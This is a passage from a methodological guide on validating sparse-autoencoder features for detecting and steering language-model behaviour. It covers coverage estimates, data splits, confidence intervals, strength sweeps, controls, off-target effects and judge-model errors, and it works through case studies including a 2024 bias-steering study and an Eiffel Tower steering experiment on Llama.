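| A, apologies | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30% |
| C, formal apologies | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5% |
| All unselected features | | | 45% |
| Reconstruction error | | | 20% |

A and C account for only 35%, much less than the probes suggested. Both results can be right, because if another feature is active on the same apologies as A, a probe can be just as accurate without it, but that feature could still produce an apology after you suppress A. The lower figure is therefore more useful as a warning if you plan to suppress features.

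You can then list the unselected features by their share. If a feature for admitting fault accounts for 15%, the search probably missed it. If one for polite language accounts for 12%, it may only show that the apologies in the contrast set were more polite than the other texts. The selected features therefore don't need to account for 100%.

A high share doesn't guarantee good steering either. Conmy and Nanda's *Activation Steering with SAEs* rebuilt a steering vector for weddings from SAE features in GPT-2 XL, and the result steered slightly worse than the original. For anger, a single feature steered better than the full steering vector.

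**Look at individual texts.** An average can hide absorption, so it helps to examine the apologies on which A and C are silent. A score from Karvonen and colleagues can show which other features take over. If **p** is the direction of a probe for apologies and *a*ᵢ is a feature's activation, then for a text where the main features supply too little of **p**:

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{i\in\text{absorbing}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{i\in\text{absorbing}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p} + \sum_{i\in\text{main}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

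The absorbing features are the few other features that contribute most to **p**. In an email that says "we take full responsibility", A and C might contribute nothing while the feature for admitting fault contributes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, for a score of 1. In another email, A might contribute 1.2 and the other features 0.4, for a score of 0.25. Dvořák's result for capitalised words is a reason to repeat the calculation with random directions and to ablate any feature that stands out.

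**Search a second dictionary.** Feature numbers don't carry over, but you can compare the texts on which the selected features are active. Suppose you have 100 new apologies:

| | Second dictionary: active | Second dictionary: silent |
|---|---|---|
| First dictionary: active | 66 | 14 |
| First dictionary: silent | 9 | 11 |

The nine apologies that only the second dictionary detected are the most informative. If they all admit fault without using the word "sorry", you can search the first dictionary again using only examples like these. If you find a suitable feature, the first search missed it. Otherwise, the first dictionary may not have one, and you could use the second dictionary's features instead.

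The second dictionary should be as independent of the first as possible. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so two of them may agree more than independently trained dictionaries would.

You can check whether a probe on the raw activation vectors detects the 11 apologies that both dictionaries missed. If it doesn't, training the same probe at other layers is worth doing before searching more dictionaries at this layer.

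## How to validate a chosen feature or set of features

A search ends with one or more candidate features and some evidence that they match the concept. Validation tests them on examples that played no part in the search. The steps are:

1. Write down what would count as success.
2. Split the examples into separate sets for selecting features, tuning the steering strength and testing.
3. Test what the features detect, using hard negatives and paraphrases.
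4. Try a range of strengths on the tuning prompts, fix one, and use it on the test prompts.
5. Run the same test on controls, such as random features and a plain prompt.
6. Measure what else changed in the model's behaviour.
7. Estimate how much of the concept the features cover.
8. Record every failure.

### Pass criteria for monitoring, promoting and suppressing

The criteria depend on what you want the features for. Here are some possible ones for apologies in customer-service emails:

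| | Monitoring | Promoting | Suppressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Flag emails that contain an apology | Make the model apologise | Stop the model apologising |
| Test texts | Ordinary emails and hard negatives | Complaints that the model usually answers without an apology | Complaints that it usually answers with one |
| Pass mark | At least 90% recall and at most 0.1% false alarms | An apology in at least 80% of replies | An apology in at most 5% of replies |
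| Most important check | Detection | Effect on the output | Coverage |

A feature used for monitoring doesn't have to affect the output, so you can skip the steering tests. A feature used to promote apologies can pass validation even if it is never active on an apology. Suppression is the hardest to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the model apologises in less than 5% of replies, you need about 60 replies with no apologies. Tests of promotion and suppression also need a limit on damage, such as a maximum drop in the share of replies that answer the customer's question.

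Writing the criteria before you see the results stops you from adjusting them to fit. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for features that switch a chat model from one writing style to another, and set three criteria in advance that a feature had to meet at some steering strength. The original style had to be at least 30 percentage points less common than at its peak. Fewer than 10% of outputs could be degenerate, meaning very short or stuck on one word or character. The average negative log-probability of the text under the unsteered model had to stay below twice its normal value.

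They reported that their main example from Qwen3-1.7B failed this rule, partly because that last figure was 6.8 times its normal value. They also concluded that the log-probability test was poor, because a real change of style makes text more surprising. If you find a flaw like this in your own criteria, you can change them, but you then need new test examples.

### Why selecting, tuning and testing need separate examples

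Suppose you have 50 candidate features and none of them has any effect. The model apologises in 10% of its replies anyway. You steer with each candidate on 20 prompts and count the apologies. Any one candidate has a 4.3% chance of scoring 5 or more by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 50 does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^{50} = 0.89$$

You would probably find a feature that seems to raise the rate of apologies from 10% to at least 25%. If that feature had no real effect and you tested it again on 20 new prompts, you would expect two apologies, and the chance of five or more would again be 4.3%.

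Tuning the strength causes the same problem. If you try 14 strengths for each candidate and report the best, every candidate gets 14 chances to score well by luck. You therefore need one set of prompts for choosing the strength and another for measuring the final result.

Even without any selection, 20 prompts give only a rough estimate. If a feature succeeds on 18 of 20, its success rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. This is the Wilson interval, where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96:

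$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 180 successes out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%. The simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives 77% to 103% for 18 out of 20, and an interval of zero width for 20 out of 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred examples. It found that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also performed poorly at these sample sizes.

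All of these intervals assume that the examples are independent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 12 replies to each of eight prompts and found a certain phrase in 87.5% of them. Treating the 96 replies as independent gave an interval of 79% to 93%. Resampling whole prompts widened it to 77% to 97%, and even that interval is rough with only eight prompts. Using 200 different prompts is therefore better than using 20 prompts ten times each.

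Different wordings of the same text also belong in the same set. For the study of contradiction and paradox, Lee wrote 17 families of statements, each with an original, three rewordings and a coherent control. Lee kept each family together when splitting the data, and so never trained a classifier on one wording of a case and tested it on another.

If you have too few prompts for separate tuning and test sets, you can use cross-validation. Jørgensen and Hansen had 20 instructions for each feature. They chose the strength on 15 of them, scored it on the other five, rotated through all four splits and repeated the whole process ten times. This avoids scoring a strength on the prompts you used to choose it, but the result still rests on only 20 instructions.

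### Testing detection

The test set should include new apologies, paraphrases that avoid the usual words, hard negatives and a large sample of ordinary text. Suppose a candidate gives these results:

| Texts | Share on which the feature is active |
|---|---|
| 200 new apologies | 92% |
| 200 apologies without "sorry", "apologise" or "regret" | 35% |
| 200 hard negatives, such as "a sorry-looking garden" | 40% |
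| 3,000 ordinary emails without an apology | 1% |

The other rows suggest that this feature mostly detects certain words, although it looks excellent in the first row alone. It fails as a monitor, though it might still make the model apologise. Another quick check for word detection is to insert the feature's top tokens into unrelated text, as Ma and colleagues did.

The activation threshold for validation should be the one you plan to use. Ma and colleagues used a much higher threshold for false positives than for misses, which makes sense when you want clear counterexamples, but a monitor classifies every text using a single threshold.

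Comparing a feature with simple baselines can show whether it carries information beyond length and vocabulary. Lee trained a classifier on Gemma's activation vectors to separate coherent statements from the rest. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 0.79 at the best layer. A classifier that used only the number of tokens reached 0.54, and those that used words or short strings of letters reached at most 0.52, so length and vocabulary can't explain most of the result. You can run the same comparison for a single feature.

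### Sweeping the strength

The same steering strength can be a small change in one model and a large one in another. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, the average length of the activation vector at the steered layer was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A steering vector of length 10 is less than 1% of that average in Qwen but almost 30% in Llama. Expressing strength as a share of the typical activation length therefore helps when comparing models.

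The right strength also varies between features in the same dictionary. *Look Before You Steer* compares two features and finds that the one whose decoder direction has many close neighbours triggers refusals at a much lower strength than the isolated one. If you test every candidate at the same strength, you might reject good features because that strength is too low for some and too high for others.

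A sweep can also show that a label is wrong. One of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Qwen features was most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature at −1000 removed the disclaimers, but so did amplifying it. At +500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead. Someone who tested only −1000 would have missed this and concluded that the label was right.

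Part of that effect came from damage to the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 replies had varied wording and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for repeated words and very short replies had flagged none of the damaged replies. It missed those that repeated whole phrases with small variations. Comparing each reply's share of distinct words with that of unsteered replies to the same prompts would catch most of this repetition.

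Gemma provides a cleaner case. Suppressing a similar feature at −200 lowered the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1%, but the model also began to speak as "we" in 100% of replies, up from 5.6%. The text was almost as varied as normal, so no measure of fluency would have revealed the change, and validation therefore needs to include reading some of the outputs.

It makes sense to report the whole curve of effect against steering strength, as well as the chosen strength. If a feature works at strength 8 but not at 7 or 9, the result may be luck, and even if it isn't, the feature would be hard to use.

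### Controls

Each control answers a different objection:

| Control | What you learn if it works as well as the chosen feature |
|---|---|
| Random features, matched in activation frequency and size of intervention | Any change of this size might have the same effect |
| Related features, such as politeness or sympathy | The effect isn't specific to apologies |
| Difference-in-means vector | The dictionary isn't needed for this concept |
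| Plain prompt | Steering isn't needed |

The **random features** need to match the candidate in how often they activate and how large a change they make, because rare and common features can behave differently and a bigger change does more damage. When you add a direction, the random vector should have the same length as the candidate's. When you set features to zero, the random ones should have activations similar to the candidate's on the test texts, because zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing and would make the candidate look good by comparison.

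The number of random features also matters. A candidate that is no better than a random feature has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random features by luck. Lowering that chance to 1 in 100 takes 99 random features.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show why one kind of control may not be enough. They suppressed three Qwen features together, all related to philosophical or self-descriptive language. In 7 of 72 outputs, recipes and instructions for changing a tyre turned into templates full of meaningless codes. They then tried 50 random directions that changed the activation vectors by about the same amount, and only 6 of 2,400 outputs contained such codes.

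That rules out the size of the change as the explanation, but suppressing any three meaningful features might have had the same effect. They tested five other sets of three features, all active on ordinary instructions but unrelated to the original three. None of the 360 outputs contained the codes. The other sets damaged the text in other ways, and 8% to 54% of their outputs were degenerate, compared with 4% for the original set. If they had measured only whether the text was damaged, the original three features would have looked less important than random choices.

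Comparing the chosen feature with **related features** tests whether its effect is specific to the concept. If a politeness feature raises the rate of apologies as much as the "apology" feature does, the "apology" feature may be producing apologies only by making the model more polite.

The **difference-in-means vector** should come from the same layer and the same examples you used to select the feature, and you should tune its strength as carefully as the feature's. You should also try a few wordings of the **prompt**. In AxBench, prompting did far better than any SAE feature. A feature that works less well than a prompt may still be worth studying, but you would need another reason to use it for control.

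### The 2024 study of social bias

Many of the checks people now run when steering go back to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The paper tested 29 features from a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them about social bias or politics. The researchers had identified these features by the text that activates them. They ran every evaluation on every feature, so a test of age bias could reveal an off-target effect of a gender feature.

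They tried steering strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had relatively little effect on accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. To their surprise, this range was the same for all 29 features.

In an appendix, Durmus and colleagues (2024) test a feature for awareness of gender bias by having the model complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" at different steering strengths. Without steering, the model produced several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". When the feature was amplified at strength 5, the model wrote "she" and added a comment about gender in nursing. At strength 12, the completion was about men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

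Off-target effects appeared even within the usable range:

| Feature, raised from −5 to 5 | On-target effect | Off-target effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50% | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% | |

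The figures for political answers seem to be percentage points. The anti-abortion feature did not seem to be active on text about immigration, but it changed answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did. Someone who tested only the anti-abortion feature on immigration questions might have concluded that it was a feature for opposing immigration.

Amplifying the "gender bias awareness" feature also increased the gender bias score, even though its label might lead you to choose it to reduce bias. The label described only the topic of the text that activates the feature, so it didn't show the direction of the feature's effect. Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested, though the neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy.

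Prompts had off-target effects as well. When Durmus and colleagues gave the model different opinions on abortion in the prompt, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. A fair comparison should therefore include the off-target effects of prompting too.

The study did not include random features, so it doesn't show how much of the 13% rise in age bias an unrelated feature would also have caused. It also relied on multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each, which the researchers describe as noisy.

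### What later work adds on off-target effects

Experiments on other behaviours found similar costs. In *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024), steering improved safety behaviour but damaged unrelated abilities.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* introduces measures that don't depend on a particular list of evaluations. Stability is how similar a feature's effect on the output is from one context to another. Collateral spread counts how many features in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the effect on the output:

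$$\text{collateral per effect} = \frac{\text{later features that change by more than 0.05}}{\text{size of the change in the output scores}}$$

The score divides the number of later features changed by the change in the output, because otherwise a feature that does almost nothing would look very clean. Suppose one feature changes 20 later features and shifts the output by 10 units, while another changes 6 and shifts the output by 1 unit. Their scores are 2 and 6, so the second feature causes more disturbance relative to its effect, even though it changes fewer later features.

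Evan Duan, who wrote the paper, measured 300 features in each of four models. Duan then tried to predict from properties such as crowding which features would steer cleanly, and tested the predictions on new features and new contexts. The groups had similar predicted effect sizes:

| Model | Stability: predicted clean | Predicted messy | Collateral per effect: predicted clean | Predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
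| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The predictions clearly helped in GPT-2. In Llama they reduced collateral by about a quarter but made no significant difference to stability, while in Pythia they improved stability but made no significant difference to collateral. The gain in Gemma was very small. The best predictor also differed between models, so these predictions can help you decide which features to test first but can't replace the test.

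Collateral spread doesn't take the concept into account either. An apology feature ought to change later features for regret and responsibility, and the score counts those changes the same way as unwanted ones. You still need to test specific behaviors that should stay the same, such as thanking customers, declining requests politely and giving correct information about refunds.

### Coverage and failures

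For suppression, the coverage estimates from the previous section should use test examples too. If you choose features because they account for a large share of the difference between two sets of texts, that share will probably be smaller on new texts. It also helps to test the model on prompts that strongly elicit the concept. A model that no longer apologises for a late parcel might still apologise when the customer writes "I deserve an apology".

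A useful record of failures includes the concepts with no suitable feature, the number of candidates and strengths you tried, and the prompts on which the chosen feature failed. Readers need the number of candidates to interpret a score of 5 out of 20, because the best of 50 candidates could reach that score by chance. Including the failed concepts also lets them estimate how often the search works. If 30 of 100 concepts pass, the success rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 40%.

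### Errors by the judge model

Most steering tests rely on a language model to decide whether the concept is in the text. Jørgensen and Hansen published several outputs that received a concept rating of 0, which makes the whole AxBench score 0:

| Concept | What the steered model wrote |
|---|---|
| Ornithology | A life of Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" raised among finches and sparrows |
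| Training | A picture of a house made from the word "hypertrophy" |
| Spain | Computer code with a comment and a message in Spanish |
| Cavalry | An explanation of "the horse is ready to eat" |

The rating for the bird biography is clearly wrong. The others are more debatable, since a horse is not cavalry and Spanish is not Spain. This is one reason to give the judge a definition of the concept along with its name. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest including a few scored examples in the judge's instructions.

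The judge can also give scores that are too high. In one case, the instruction was to suggest names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. The model, steered with a dinosaur feature, suggested names for a "dinosaur-themed YouTube channel", and the judge gave it full marks for following the instruction.

Jørgensen and Hansen's student trial found no clear sign that the judge favours one steering method, but it was too small to rule this out.

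If people label some of the outputs, you can correct for the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with the judge's sensitivity *q*₁, the share of true positives that it accepts, and its specificity *q*₀, the share of true negatives that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share *p* of all outputs, the usual estimate of the true rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

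Suppose the judge finds an apology in 40% of steered replies, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rate is 0.35/0.65, or 54%. But if the sensitivity was estimated from only 50 human-labelled apologies, its interval is roughly 56% to 81%. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 46% to 68%, before counting other sources of error.

A correction for the judge's errors on one method's outputs may not suit another's. Suppose steering and prompting both produce an apology in 60% of replies, but the judge recognises 95% of the fluent apologies from prompting and only 70% of the awkward ones from steering. If its specificity is 0.95 for both, the judge would report 59% for prompting and 44% for steering. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one calibration set between models without a good reason, and warns that even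 a small remaining bias can create a false winner when two models are nearly tied. For a steering test, this means labelling a separate set of outputs for each method, preferably without knowing which method produced each output.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and chose the Eiffel Tower as the concept before searching for features. He searched feature labels on Neuronpedia and kept 19 features in seven layers whose strongest examples were clearly about the tower, rejecting those that seemed to represent Paris, towers in general or fragments of the word "Eiffel".

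Layer 15, in the middle of the model, had one clear Eiffel Tower feature. The tokens its decoder direction promotes most include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", which are unrelated to the tower. A search of output-based labels would probably have missed this feature, and an output-score filter might well have rejected it. The feature could still make the model write about the tower, presumably through its effect on later layers.

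Louapre tested a range of steering strengths on 50 prompts. Below 5, steering had no visible effect. Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear in the responses, but fluency and relevance dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the model wrote "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, about half the typical length of the activation vector at that layer and 1.8 times the feature's highest recorded activation. Anthropic had clamped the Golden Gate feature to ten times its maximum, but in Louapre's test, strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Louapre could not explain the difference.

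No single strength suited every prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business didn't mention the tower. At 11, the business ideas did mention it, but the answer to "Who are you?" was gibberish.

Louapre split 800 instructions into 400 for tuning and 400 for the final evaluation. At a strength of 8.5, the average ratings on the evaluation set were 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency, each out of 2. The combined score was 0.44, almost the same as the 0.45 from the sweep, so choosing the best strength does not seem to have inflated the result much. Prompting the model to mention the tower in every response scored 1.67.

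Clamping the feature produced more replies that mentioned the tower than adding the direction did, without lowering fluency or relevance. Wu and colleagues had found the opposite for Gemma. Louapre suggests that clamping may counteract other features that suppress mentions of the tower, but did not test this. Lowering the sampling temperature and penalizing repeated words then made the text more fluent.

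Louapre also steered two features together, and then eight from four layers. This improved fluency and relevance slightly, but the tower appeared a little less often. Louapre thinks the features may be redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 share several of their strongest examples. The search for the best combination of steering strengths may also have failed, because the scores were very noisy.

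This case follows much of the procedure. Louapre fixed the concept in advance, separated tuning from testing, compared the result with a good prompt, and reported that about 20% of prompts still received a zero on at least one rating. The judge was too literal and sometimes rejected references to Paris or to a large metal structure, so the concept ratings may be somewhat low. But the gap between 0.44 and 1.67 for basic steering is too large for this to explain, especially since fluency was also poor.

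The experiment also left out other validation steps. Louapre judged what the feature detects by reading its strongest examples, but didn't test it on hard negatives such as texts about Tokyo Tower or the Statue of Liberty. He seems to have compared clamping with adding on the evaluation prompts, so the final score isn't fully independent of that choice, though the bias is probably small with 400 prompts and so few options. Steering with random directions of the same length would have shown how much of the loss of fluency came from the size of the push alone. The most useful addition would have been a comparison with a difference-in-means vector for the Eiffel Tower. Without it, the experiment shows that this feature can steer the model, but not that finding it in a dictionary was better than averaging the activations on a few hundred sentences about the tower.
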